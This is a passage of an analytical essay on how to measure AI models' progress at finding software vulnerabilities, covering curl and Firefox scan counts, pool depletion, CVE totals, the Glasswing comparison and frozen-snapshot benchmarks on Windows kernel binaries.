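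In November an Anthropic service called OSS-Scanner sent curl another 45 claimed vulnerabilities, by coincidence the same number as above. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The maintainers confirmed 11 percent of the claims, compared with one in five for Mythos.

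The November search found five, compared with one in the May scan, even though curl had repaired about fifty vulnerabilities in between. Curl had also raised its standard for the lowest severity rating, so it dismissed some reports it would once have accepted. The result suggests that the May scan fell well short of what Anthropic's models could find in curl. How much of the difference came from a better model is unknown, because Stenberg did not think Anthropic had said which model the service uses. The November code also contained six months of new changes, which may account for some of the difference.

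A weak trial is the best supported of the three explanations. Curl had plenty of flaws, and both AISLE and Anthropic's service later found more than the Mythos scan did. Mythos may still have been no better than earlier tools, and the AISLE results make that somewhat more plausible. But one scan by one person could not have reliably revealed even a threefold advantage.

### What lay behind 423 fixes in Firefox

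Unlike curl, Firefox had little history of successful AI searches before Mythos. Mozilla's early trials of language models had produced little, and Mozilla used Mythos within a couple of months of the first successful search, which Anthropic reported in February. A large count for Firefox would fit Stenberg's view of curl, since he expected Mythos, or many of its rivals, to find a huge number of problems in any project that had not yet used the new tools.

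Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. It said that 111 of the bugs found internally in the April total fell roughly into thirds, or about 37 each.

| Source of the April fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same harness with other models | about 37 |
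| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The well-known figure of 271 is a count for one release. When fixes are counted by searcher, Mythos accounts for about 308 in April, nearly three quarters of the total.

The last two rows of the table add up to about 78 fixes that came from neither Mythos nor Mozilla's harness. That is between two and a half and four times the monthly total for 2025. Some outside finders were presumably using AI models too, and Mozilla noted a marked rise in their reports. More people were searching Firefox, or searching it harder, so comparing April with 2025 would attribute some of the general increase to Mythos.

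The third row is the closest thing in the record to a comparison between models. In one month, with the same harness, Mythos accounted for about 308 fixes and all other models for about 37, a ratio of roughly eight to one. If the other models went first and found the easier flaws, depletion would make this ratio understate Mythos's advantage. But Mozilla has not said how many files each model searched or how long it ran. Engineers are likely to give a promising new model most of the machines, which would make the ratio overstate its advantage.

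Mozilla's engineers said that a new model improved every stage of the work, from finding possible bugs to writing test cases and explaining the bugs. They had used the same system with Opus 4.6, so they were well placed to notice a difference. Their account is reasonable evidence that Mythos was better, but they gave no numbers for the improvement.

### From 22 to 271 to 81

Both the model and the harness changed between the first two Firefox counts. Mozilla had also connected its harness to its system for merging duplicates and tracking fixes.

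The searches also covered different code. Ben Asher and colleagues had scanned nearly 6,000 files, whereas Mozilla searched particular files and functions, chosen using both human judgement and automatic signals. Mozilla began with escapes from the sandbox. For these, the model could assume that an attacker already controlled the process that displays web pages, and it could even rewrite that part of Firefox's code. Fuzzers have difficulty finding such flaws, so fewer of them had probably been found already.

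More people also worked on the results, with over 100 contributing code to the repair effort. A count of fixed bugs leaves out any flaw that nobody had time to confirm or repair, so a team of ten with the same model might have reported a much smaller number for April.

The counting rules for Opus and Mythos differed in ways that partly cancel out. Mozilla gave separate identifiers to flaws that Anthropic reported from outside, so counting identifiers would rank Opus far above Mythos, whose 271 flaws share three. But the figure of 22 for Opus leaves out most of what it found, since Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from that search, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla rated similar shares of the vulnerabilities as high severity, 64 percent for Opus and 66 percent for Mythos. It rated 80 of the other Mythos flaws as moderate and 11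 as low. Trivial flaws therefore don't explain the larger Mythos count, at least compared with the Opus count.

Depletion matters much more for the third count, GPT-6 Cyber's 81. Mozilla removed well over 500 security bugs between the start of February and the end of April, and it planned to start scanning each new code change automatically. All 81 of GPT-6 Cyber's flaws were high-severity, so the fair comparison is with the 180 high-severity flaws from Mythos.

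The meaning of these two numbers depends on how much of the pool Mythos had found. The next table shows four possibilities, assuming that all high-severity flaws were equally easy to find, that both models searched the same code, and that nothing else added or removed flaws between the searches.

| Share of the pool that Mythos found | Flaws left for GPT-6 Cyber | Share of those that GPT-6 Cyber found |
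|---|---|---|
| 20% | 720 | 11% |
| 40% | 270 | 30% |
| 55% | 147 | 55% |
| 65% | 97 | 84% |

The counts of 180 and 81 are therefore consistent with GPT-6 Cyber being about half as good as Mythos, equally good, or clearly better, and nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The calculation's simplifying assumptions could also bias the result in either direction. Mozilla continued to fix flaws between April and November, and those that remained were probably harder to find than average, so the calculation is likely to underrate GPT-6 Cyber. But programmers also added new code in those months, and GPT-6 Cyber may have searched parts of Firefox that Mythos had not. Both would have made its task easier than the table implies.

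### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos was a real advance. Its review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes discovering flaws from developing exploits for them, which the publicity had treated as one skill.

For exploit development, the review combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some critics had thought the two models were equally capable. According to Epoch AI, they thought so because some tests had used an early version of Mythos that was close to GPT-5.5, and because several of the first benchmarks were too nearly solved to distinguish between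 strong models.

Depletion does not affect these scores, because each model is tested on the same set of old vulnerabilities, regardless of what earlier models solved. For discovery, Epoch AI found no comparable benchmark that was still hard enough, so it had to rely on counts from the field. At 21 large organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above in May.

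Epoch AI was cautious about this rise, mainly because spending had also gone up. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. With that much extra searching, an older model might have found many of the same flaws. The review also cites a claim by AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had chosen to display. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because recognising a flaw in a suspicious piece of code is usually easier than finding that code in a large program.

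One test in the review comes close to measuring discovery on fixed code. It is an unpublished Anthropic benchmark that credits a model for crashing a program. Mythos Preview succeeded in 76.7 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5 percent. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that found the 22 Firefox flaws, so the two comparisons are not equivalent. Even so, a 15-percentage-point advantage is far smaller than the twelvefold difference between 22 and 271, which suggests that effort and technique contributed a good deal to the larger number.

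On curl, Epoch AI inferred that earlier AI tools seemed to have found everything that Mythos would otherwise have been able to find. The review appeared on 11 June, two weeks before curl published its 18 new vulnerabilities, and the later record makes this inference hard to defend. It would follow only if one scan had shown the limit of what Mythos could do. (The review also credits the scan with four false positives, whereas Stenberg counted three and an ordinary bug.)

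Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was uncertain. It thought the practical gains in discovery came more from fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The curl scan only partly supports the claim about false positives. Nearly all of the reported bugs were real, but the maintainers accepted only one of the five claimed vulnerabilities, and Mythos had ranked that one fourth in its recommended order of disclosure.

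The two skills are also hard to separate in practice. Mozilla's harness prompted models for a working test case, so a model that is better at triggering flaws will have a higher discovery count even if it flags the same suspicious code as its predecessor. Some of the rise in Firefox's numbers could therefore reflect the improvement that Epoch AI did measure.

### What the order of the searches can reveal

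A higher count from a later search is some evidence of progress, but a lower count is hardly any evidence of decline. Mythos found more flaws in Firefox than Opus had, even though Mozilla had already removed the ones Opus found. Depletion can't explain that increase, so it must have come from a better model, a better harness, more effort, different code or newly added flaws. When GPT-6 Cyber then found fewer, changes in the same factors could have been responsible, but depletion could also explain much of the drop.

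Later discoveries can also correct the assessment of an earlier search if someone records when each flaw entered the code. The curl project does this for every vulnerability, so anyone can check that at least ten of the flaws Mythos missed were already in the code when it searched. The same check is much harder for Firefox because Mozilla groups flaws under shared identifiers.

To rank the models, an evaluator would need to rerun the older one on the later code with equal effort. Curl came close to this by accident when AISLE returned after Mythos and kept finding old flaws, but AISLE's effort is unknown and its tool may have changed. Mozilla came closer because it ran several models through one harness in the same month. If it published which files each model searched and how many tokens each used, the 308 fixes and the 37 could be compared fairly.

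## Industry-wide counts and whether the pool is shrinking

Curl and Firefox are only two programs, so industry-wide totals might better show whether the world's software is running short of flaws that people and tools can find. So far those totals have risen steeply.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reports 39,638 CVE records published from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased in every class of vulnerability, but six of the organisations that issue identifiers, including GitHub, Oracle, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, accounted for two thirds of the increase.

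The Linux kernel had about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to version 6.19. The count rose to about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). AI tools caught most of the bugs in the recent releases, and most of the CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features. Counts also rose at large vendors. The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities, compared with 309 a year earlier, and that one Chrome update fixed 433, compared with 11.

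In September, Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was changing how fast people find flaws and which types they find. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that half of the flaws Google judged likely to be AI discoveries would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google rated 58 percent of the likely AI finds as medium risk, compared with 28 percent of the others. Google thinks much of the difference arises because researchers tend to aim their AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly, so it may not mean that AI is better at finding serious flaws.

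The total can rise while the pool shrinks if people search more or use better tools. Lbath and colleagues found that CVE records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, so at least part of the rise is probably due to more people searching.

### Why CVE totals are a poor measure

Even the basic count varies by source. Google's total for January 2026 was 5,045, which is 17 percent higher than the 4,302 counted by Lbath and colleagues.

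A larger problem is that software makers don't have to assign CVE identifiers to flaws they find themselves (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). A company can therefore remove hundreds of flaws from its code without adding to the CVE total. If it later publishes its internal finds, the total rises even if its searches are no more productive than before.

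In 2026, Mozilla stopped grouping the memory-safety flaws that its staff find and began publishing a separate advisory for each one. If each advisory gets its own identifier, the 316 Firefox bugs that shared three identifiers in April would now add 316 to the CVE total instead of 3, even though the number of bugs found would be the same.

Such changes make one result from the public records harder to interpret. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of records vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while the number of third-party records rose 1.6 times. They infer that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far. That is plausible, but some of the difference could come from vendors publishing internal finds that they would once have kept to themselves or grouped together.

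Most of the records also don't name the tool used, so counting those that credit an AI system certainly understates AI's share of the increase. There were 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, a rise that accounts for only about 4 percent of the total increase. VulnCheck, a security company, reports in *ai assisted vulnerability discovery* that Chrome's CVEs increased by 563 percent and considers AI the most likely cause, but it had no confirmation of which tools Google had used.

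Severity ratings depend on the scale, so they don't solve the problem. By the standard severity scores, 56 percent of the records from July to October 2026 were critical or high, up from 46 percent in 2025. Under Google's own ratings, only about 3 percent of flaws are high-risk. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of these high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. Google attributes that increase to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors concentrating their disclosures in particular cycles.

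### The Glasswing comparison

Comparing companies with and without a new tool avoids some of these problems, because changes that affect everyone's CVE count cancel out. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes such a comparison using Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. The group with access is the twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from all its models.

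Mosk counted each firm's disclosed vulnerabilities per month from October 2025 to September 2026 and compared the proportional growth of the two groups after access began. This design, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that their disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. The groups' trends did not differ significantly before access, and repeating the analysis with a pretend launch date one year earlier showed no effect.

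The next table converts the study's main estimates into percentages.

| Flaws counted | Comparison firms | Extra growth at Glasswing firms |
|---|---|---|
| All | Chinese | 119% |
| Memory-safety | Chinese | 90% |
| All other types | Chinese | 116% |
| High-impact | Chinese | 151% |
| Present in unusually many releases | Chinese | 79% |
| All, until May 2026 | 26 large non-Chinese firms | 40% |

The first estimate amounts to about 36 extra disclosures per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. It is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that spans an increase of roughly 46 to 228 percent.

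The last estimate is much smaller, and by one of the study's two tests it could be due to chance. The gap is worrying because the 26 firms in that comparison are more like the Glasswing firms. But the comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. In those two months the comparison with Chinese firms also gives fairly modest increases, of 27 and 68 percent, so the short period may explain most of the gap.

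Mosk calls memory-safety flaws "AI-exposed" because they often crash the program, so a model can easily check its own guesses. The label describes the type of flaw, whether or not AI found it. If Mythos had helped only with such flaws, their count should have risen much more than the count of other flaws, but it didn't. The count of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also roughly doubled.

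The companies might have released a backlog of flaws they already knew about. To test this, Mosk measured the time between reserving an identifier and publishing it. The median for Glasswing firms fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. This is good evidence against a backlog of reserved identifiers, but a vendor may reserve an identifier only when the fix is ready, so the test could miss flaws the vendor had known about for longer.

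Mythos may not have caused the whole increase. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, but that accounts for only about a third of the rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. If newcomers with public AI models preferred to search famous American products, the comparison with Chinese firms would wrongly attribute some of the newcomers' discoveries to Mythos.

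### Signs of depletion in the Glasswing data

Mosk also followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers whose 2024 finds were all in Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that code than expected from a comparison with researchers who had no 2024 finds there. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and they were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

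Outside researchers would show this pattern if a stronger competitor had depleted the code they usually search. But the researchers may instead have moved to other code before their finds ran out, because they expected more competition. Credits record discoveries, not hours of searching, so the data can't separate the two explanations. The effect is also small in absolute terms, at about one fewer flaw every two years for each researcher who had worked mainly on Glasswing code, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

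The code still contained many flaws, since the number found only by newcomers roughly quadrupled in the same products. Industry totals are also harder to interpret because experienced researchers move between vendors' products. A vendor's count may rise without any new tool or new flaws in its code because researchers have left a competitor's code to search the vendor's.

Attackers search the same pool, so a fall in the number of flaws they exploit before disclosure would be another sign that defenders are emptying it. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited fell, but only because the firms disclosed many more. The number exploited before disclosure stayed at about four a month. Mosk notes that four a month is too few to reveal even a large change within six months, and that attackers had probably developed most of these exploits before the launch.

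The study's main limitation is that it measures disclosures rather than the flaws present or discovered. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed at the time. The study's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Public counts could therefore keep rising long after discoveries begin to slow.

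### Finite defects, context and new code

Mozilla takes the most optimistic position in the dispute over where these rising counts will lead, claiming that "the defects are finite." If a program contains a limited number of flaws and AI can find every kind that a human expert can, defenders should eventually be able to find all of them. Lbath and colleagues cite practitioners who also expect the surge to end once AI tools have searched existing code.

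The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that this can't exhaust flaws that depend on social context or on distributed systems, in which many computers work together. A bank's website might reset a password for anyone who knows the customer's date of birth. The code works as intended, but it becomes unsafe once people post their birthdays online. Two services that are each secure alone can also be unsafe together if each relies on the other to check the user's permissions. New flaws of this kind can appear when people change how they use or connect software, even if the code stays the same.

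The Glasswing results are only partly relevant here. The rise in missing permission checks and similar flaws shows that recent searches cover more than crashes. But a CVE record describes a flaw in a particular product, so the totals usually exclude flaws that exist only in one organisation's combination of products. A falling CVE count would be weak evidence against Saxe's view for that reason.

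Another objection, which Lbath and colleagues attribute to the software engineer Alex Gaynor and to Stenberg, is that fixing flaws one at a time may never catch up. This could be true because the existing stock is so large that removing thousands of flaws barely affects it, or because programmers add flaws as fast as others remove them.

Any fixed version of a program has a finite number of flaws in its code, and Mozilla could be right about that pool even if Saxe is right about a wider one. In practice, they disagree about how many flaws already exist and how fast new ones appear.

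### When new flaws refill the pool

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the balance for a pool that refills as

change in pool = introduction − discovery − other removal

Introduction is the number of new flaws that enter in a given period through new code, updated components or changed settings. Other removal covers flaws that disappear without anyone finding them, for example when developers rewrite or delete the code. Linux maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers in 2026, along with the entire subsystem for ISDN, an old telephone standard. Introduction is zero in the closed-pool models described earlier.

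Faghani assumes that discovery is proportional to the number of flaws present, so a searcher that becomes twice as good finds twice as many in the same pool. We can then learn little from a constant count of discoveries, as an invented example shows. In each of two programs, people find and fix 100 flaws every period, and another 10 disappear in other ways. Programmers add 30 flaws per period to program A and 110 to program B.

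| Period | Found in each program | Pool in A | Share found in A | Pool in B | Share found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 25% | 400 | 25% |
| 2 | 100 | 320 | 31% | 400 | 25% |
| 3 | 100 | 240 | 42% | 400 | 25% |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 63% | 400 | 25% |

The published counts for programs A and B are identical, even though A's searcher has become two and a half times as good and its pool has shrunk by more than half, while nothing has changed in B.

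Now suppose that program B gets a new tool that finds 50 percent of the flaws present. The count jumps to 200, then falls to 150, 125 and eventually back to 100, even though the tool is as good as it was at the start. The pool settles at 200 instead of 400. Once it has settled, the number of discoveries must equal the number of flaws introduced minus the number removed in other ways, here 110 − 10, however good the tool is. Faghani similarly distinguishes a temporary shock, as better tools drain the existing stock, from a lasting flow that depends on new flaws.

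The jump in 2026 could be the start of such a shock. The equation can't predict how long it will last, and Faghani tested the model only on simulated networks. If the stock is very large compared with the number found each year, counts could stay high for a long time. Programmers can also lower the eventual flow by writing safer code. Lbath and colleagues report that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025, as developers moved to languages that prevent memory errors.

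Maintainers had not fixed most of the flaws that Anthropic reported by November 2026, whereas the example assumes that they fix every discovery immediately. They had fixed 464 of the 1,871 flaws that Anthropic reported after an outside firm had reviewed them, and 165 of the 3,216 that it reported directly. Unfixed flaws stay in the pool, so discoveries may have depleted it much less than the counts suggest.

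### Data that would separate the positions

The age of newly found flaws can help show whether the old stock is running out. Lbath and colleagues found that, among critical and high-severity flaws in code they could date, monthly reports of flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times their 2025 level between July and October 2026. Most of this increase followed the general rise in records, but old flaws' share of dated records also grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* describes one flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years when Google's AI search found it.

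Lbath and colleagues find "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date. That is accurate, but new tools that reach old flaws for the first time would cause the same increase even if the pool were about to run low. The evidence is also limited because most Linux kernel records have dates but only 2 to 3 percent of the others do.

If the stock of old flaws runs down, their share of discoveries should eventually fall. It would also fall if searchers lost interest in old code, so evaluators need separate results for unchanged old code and for new code. Ozment's OpenBSD study tracked one old version separately, but the 2026 totals combine old and new code. Because outsiders can't date flaws in closed-source products, Mosk used the number of affected releases as a stand-in for age. The number of flaws present in many releases rose somewhat less than the number of flaws overall, but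 the difference is well within the margin of error.

Suppose a company searched its unchanged old code and its new code with equal effort every few months. If it found fewer flaws over time in the old code but a steady number in the new, that would support both Mozilla's view of the existing stock and the view that new code will keep supplying flaws to find. If it kept finding as many flaws in the old code after thousands of fixes, using the same tool and budget, either the stock would have to be very large or the fixes would have to be creating new flaws.

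Nobody has industry-wide figures for yield per unit of effort. The number of records per credited finder fell by about a fifth in 2026, because the number of finders grew 2.6 times while the number of records naming a finder grew 2.1 times. But this measure leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, and it counts a newcomer who spent an afternoon the same as a professional team that spent a year. Newcomers received 70 percent of the credits in 2026, so the drop may reflect who was searching more than the state of the pool.

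Even accurate cost records wouldn't show whether the pool was shrinking if the tool kept improving. In the example above, program A's searcher could spend the same amount in every period and find 100 flaws each time, although the pool was shrinking fast. To detect the shrinkage, someone would have to run the original tool again in each period. It would find 100, 80, 60 and then 40 flaws in program A, but 100 every time in program B.

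## Experiments on frozen software

An evaluator comparing searchers can keep one searcher's finds from depleting the pool for the next, instead of correcting for the depletion. They give each searcher its own copy of one fixed version of the program, called a frozen snapshot, and repair nothing until every searcher has finished. In the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard flaws, the stronger searcher would then find 65 flaws instead of 27, regardless of which searcher went first.

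A snapshot also keeps out new flaws, because nobody adds code to it. But it lacks the flaws that people repaired before the snapshot date, so a test on a heavily fuzzed program still measures skill at finding flaws that fuzzers miss. Each searcher still depletes its own pool, since it normally gets no credit for reporting the same flaw twice.

### Seven models and one version of Windows

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this design in DeepBinary, a benchmark described in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They froze the Windows 11 update of 9 December 2025 and chose twelve parts of its kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft distributes these only as compiled programs, so the models had to work from machine code. The models could use a disassembler, which turns machine code into a more readable form, and a debugger for inspecting the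 running system. The researchers told them which part to examine and asked for every distinct crash, without hinting at where to look or what kind of flaw to expect.

Seven models each attempted every component once, without internet access and with a budget of 3 million output tokens per attempt. For each flaw, the model had to supply a program that crashed Windows and an explanation of the cause. An automatic judge ran each program on four fresh virtual machines. It rejected reports if it couldn't reproduce the crash or if the explanation didn't fit, and it merged two reports if one minimal repair would stop both crashes. Of the 334 reports, 248 described a valid flaw that the same model had not already reported. This total counts a flaw once for each model that found it.

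| Model | Flaws found | Found in last third of budget | Cost | Still crashed Windows in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $4,318 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $9,788 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $4,120 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $208 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $2,478 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $92 | 1 |

Sol's lead over Opus is too large to be luck. When Kim and colleagues repeated Sol's search three times with a smaller budget, the highest and lowest totals differed by at most 21 percent of the average. But the whole lead comes from three components that read disk images, where Sol found 99 flaws and Opus found 39. Each model found 17 in the other nine components, so an evaluator who tested only those nine would have rated the models equal.

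The ranking also depends on whether one measures effort in tokens or dollars. The models had equal token budgets, but DeepSeek's search cost a twentieth as much as Grok's. Each flaw cost about $11 to find with DeepSeek and $37 with Sol, so a company with little money might do better with DeepSeek, at least until DeepSeek stopped finding new flaws.

GPT-6 Sol judged the comparison and also won it. This apparent conflict of interest probably had little effect, because the judge rejected all 30 reports in which the researchers had paired real crashes with false explanations, and Claude Opus 5 gave almost identical verdicts in the same role. The researchers didn't test whether the judge wrongly merges different flaws that cause similar crashes.

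Merging reports by cause does prevent a good deal of double counting. In another test, five models reproduced ten flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Grouping their 48 reports by the chain of function calls before the crash gave 20 groups instead of ten. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly simple rule for its 77 frozen test programs. It counts crash signatures, each made up of the crash type and up to three function names. The rule needs no judge, but a model can raise its score by reaching one flaw along several routes.

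### A falling curve in a full pool

Grok found 18 flaws in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. The declining-catch method from fisheries would put the original pool at about 26 flaws, with one left. But Sol found 43 flaws in the same code in the last third of its own budget. Grok had found nearly all it could in that run, but many flaws remained.

Grok submitted as many reports in the final third as in the second third, 12 in each, but only one of the final 12 was both valid and new. It spent most of its effort reading code and ran about 1,400 experiments on the test machines, compared with Sol's 13,300.

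Sol's own counts for successive thirds of the budget were 51, 22 and 43. Anyone who stopped after the second third would have expected the next count to be even lower. The disassembler seems to have caused part of the drop. Kim and colleagues compared three disassemblers over the first two thirds of the budget, with three runs each.

| Disassembler | Sol's average, first third | Sol's average, second third |
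|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 46 | 24 |
| IDA Pro | 46 | 39 |
| Binary Ninja | 41 | 46 |

The same model, working on the same code, slowed sharply with one tool and not at all with another. The difference between the totals could be due to chance, and two components account for about two thirds of it. Even so, an evaluator who had only the Ghidra figures could easily have mistaken a limit of the tool for a shortage of flaws.

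Models also overlooked flaws in code they had opened. Each model had opened between 40 and 71 percent of the flawed functions that it never named in a report. A search can therefore cover the right code and still leave most of its flaws for later searches to find.

### What nine months of fixes removed

Kim and colleagues then ran the models' crash programs on the Windows update of September 2026. Microsoft had spent nine months repairing flaws that its staff and others had found, but the programs for 110 of the 248 findings still crashed the newer version.

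| Worst effect of the flaw | Findings | Still crashed in September | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| Elevation of privilege | 26 | 4 | 15% |
| Information disclosure | 114 | 50 | 44% |
| Denial of service | 70 | 50 | 71% |

Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and elevation of privilege gives an ordinary user control over the system. The denial-of-service flaws here only crash the system. Depletion therefore depended heavily on severity. For 48 of the 54 most serious findings that no longer worked, Microsoft had fixed the flaw the model reported. For the other six, an update blocked the crash program at some other point.

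The serious flaws went first here, whereas the earlier examples of depletion were based on the assumption that easy ones do. This is perhaps because more people look for serious flaws, or because Microsoft knew about many of the mild ones and chose not to repair them. Either way, a model that searched the September version would find a milder mix of flaws. The two most serious classes made up 26 percent of the original findings but 9 percent of those that still worked. At the bounty rates the benchmark uses, the value of the findings fell from $661,000 to $187,000. The less serious findings that Stenberg noticed in curl could have a similar cause, so they don't show that the newer tools are worse at finding serious flaws.

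The September figures also show how easily depletion can reverse a ranking. If Opus had searched the December version and Sol the September version, Opus would have reported 56 flaws. Only 46 of the flaws that Sol found in the December version would still have been there, so Sol could have looked weaker even though it finds twice as many flaws under the same conditions. Sol would probably have reported more than 46, because it could have used the saved effort to look for other flaws and because nine months of new code would have added some.

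### How many flaws the December version contained

Kim and colleagues don't estimate the size of the pool, but their counts allow two rough calculations, neither of which comes from their paper.

The first uses only the flaws that still worked in September. The 110 findings describe 70 distinct flaws, of which one model alone found 54 and two or more models found 16. If we treat the seven models as seven runs, Chao's lower bound needs the number of flaws that exactly two models found. That number can't be more than 16, so the total is at least

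70 + (6/7) × 54² / (2 × 16) ≈ 148

The bound is probably higher. The 16 shared flaws account for 56 of the 110 findings, an average of 3.5 models each, so at most about 10 of them can have been found by exactly two models. That raises the bound to about 195.

Further searching supports a figure at least this large. The researchers ran 120 more attempts with Sol, varying the disassembler and sometimes removing it. Those runs raised the number of known surviving flaws from 70 to 146. Of the 76 new flaws, 58 turned up in only one run, which suggests that many more remain.

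Flaws that are easy for one model to find tend to be easy for others, which biases the estimate downward. Chao's formula also assumes equally strong runs, but the models differ greatly in strength, which biases the estimate upward. Even if every flaw were equally easy to find, lists as unequal as these would inflate the estimated number of unseen flaws by about a fifth.

The second calculation treats Microsoft and everyone who reports flaws to it as one searcher and the seven models as another. By comparing the components before and after each security update, the researchers identified 228 vulnerabilities that were present in the December version and that Microsoft had repaired by September. The models had found 58 of them. Together with the 70 that still worked, this gives about 128 distinct flaws for the models. The two-searcher formula then gives

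128 × 228 / 58 ≈ 503

The December version would therefore have contained roughly 500 flaws, and the seven models together found about a quarter of them. Through chance alone, the estimate of the total could range from about 420 to 590.

Other errors could be larger. Some fixes stopped a model's crash program without repairing the flaw it used, so the true overlap may be below 58 and the pool larger than estimated. The models could get credit only for flaws that crash Windows, so if some of the 228 vulnerabilities can't, the estimate is too high for the kind of flaw the benchmark counts. If both sides tended to find the same easy flaws, the estimate is too low. The selective repair of serious flaws would bias the result only if the models were better or worse at finding serious flaws than mild ones.

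The two calculations are at least compatible. If the December version had 503 flaws and Microsoft repaired 228, then 275 remained in September, more than both the lower bound and the 146 already known.

Models can overlap much more on code other than Windows. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports two runs each of 24 configurations of a code scanner, which together found 265 distinct security flaws. The best configuration found 160 of them. Only 38 of the 265 (14 percent) were found by just one model, compared with 77 percent of the surviving Windows flaws. The flaws that such models can find were probably much closer to exhausted in the scanned code, although the larger number of runs also gave each flaw more chances to be found twice.

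### Mythos's flaws as a test for other models

A frozen snapshot can also show whether other models could have made a famous discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described several flaws the model had found in well-known software. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three other models on six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos or that public records linked to it with high confidence. Three were in the video software FFmpeg, and the operating systems OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Linux had one each. They gave the models the unpatched source files and told them which file to examine, but not what was wrong with it.

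Each model had three attempts at each of the six flaws, or 18 in all. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, three times on the FreeBSD flaw and twice on one of the FFmpeg flaws. The model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, on the FreeBSD flaw, and Kimi K2 never did. No model found any of the other four flaws when assigned to look for it, although GPT-5.5 came across one of them while looking for a different flaw in the same file.

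The Claude result may not come from Opus 4.7, the model named in the tables. The paper's methods section lists the model identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which points to Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. If that identifier is correct, the single success is not evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do.

David and Gervais did not run Mythos under the same conditions as its competitors, so the results do not establish that it could find flaws the others could not. Mythos might have failed most of these attempts too. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) report in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the search that produced the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs. If Mythos finds that flaw in one run out of a hundred, three attempts would all miss it 97 percent of the time. Testing on flaws chosen because Mythos found them also favours Mythos, just as testing on flaws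 Sol found would favour Sol.

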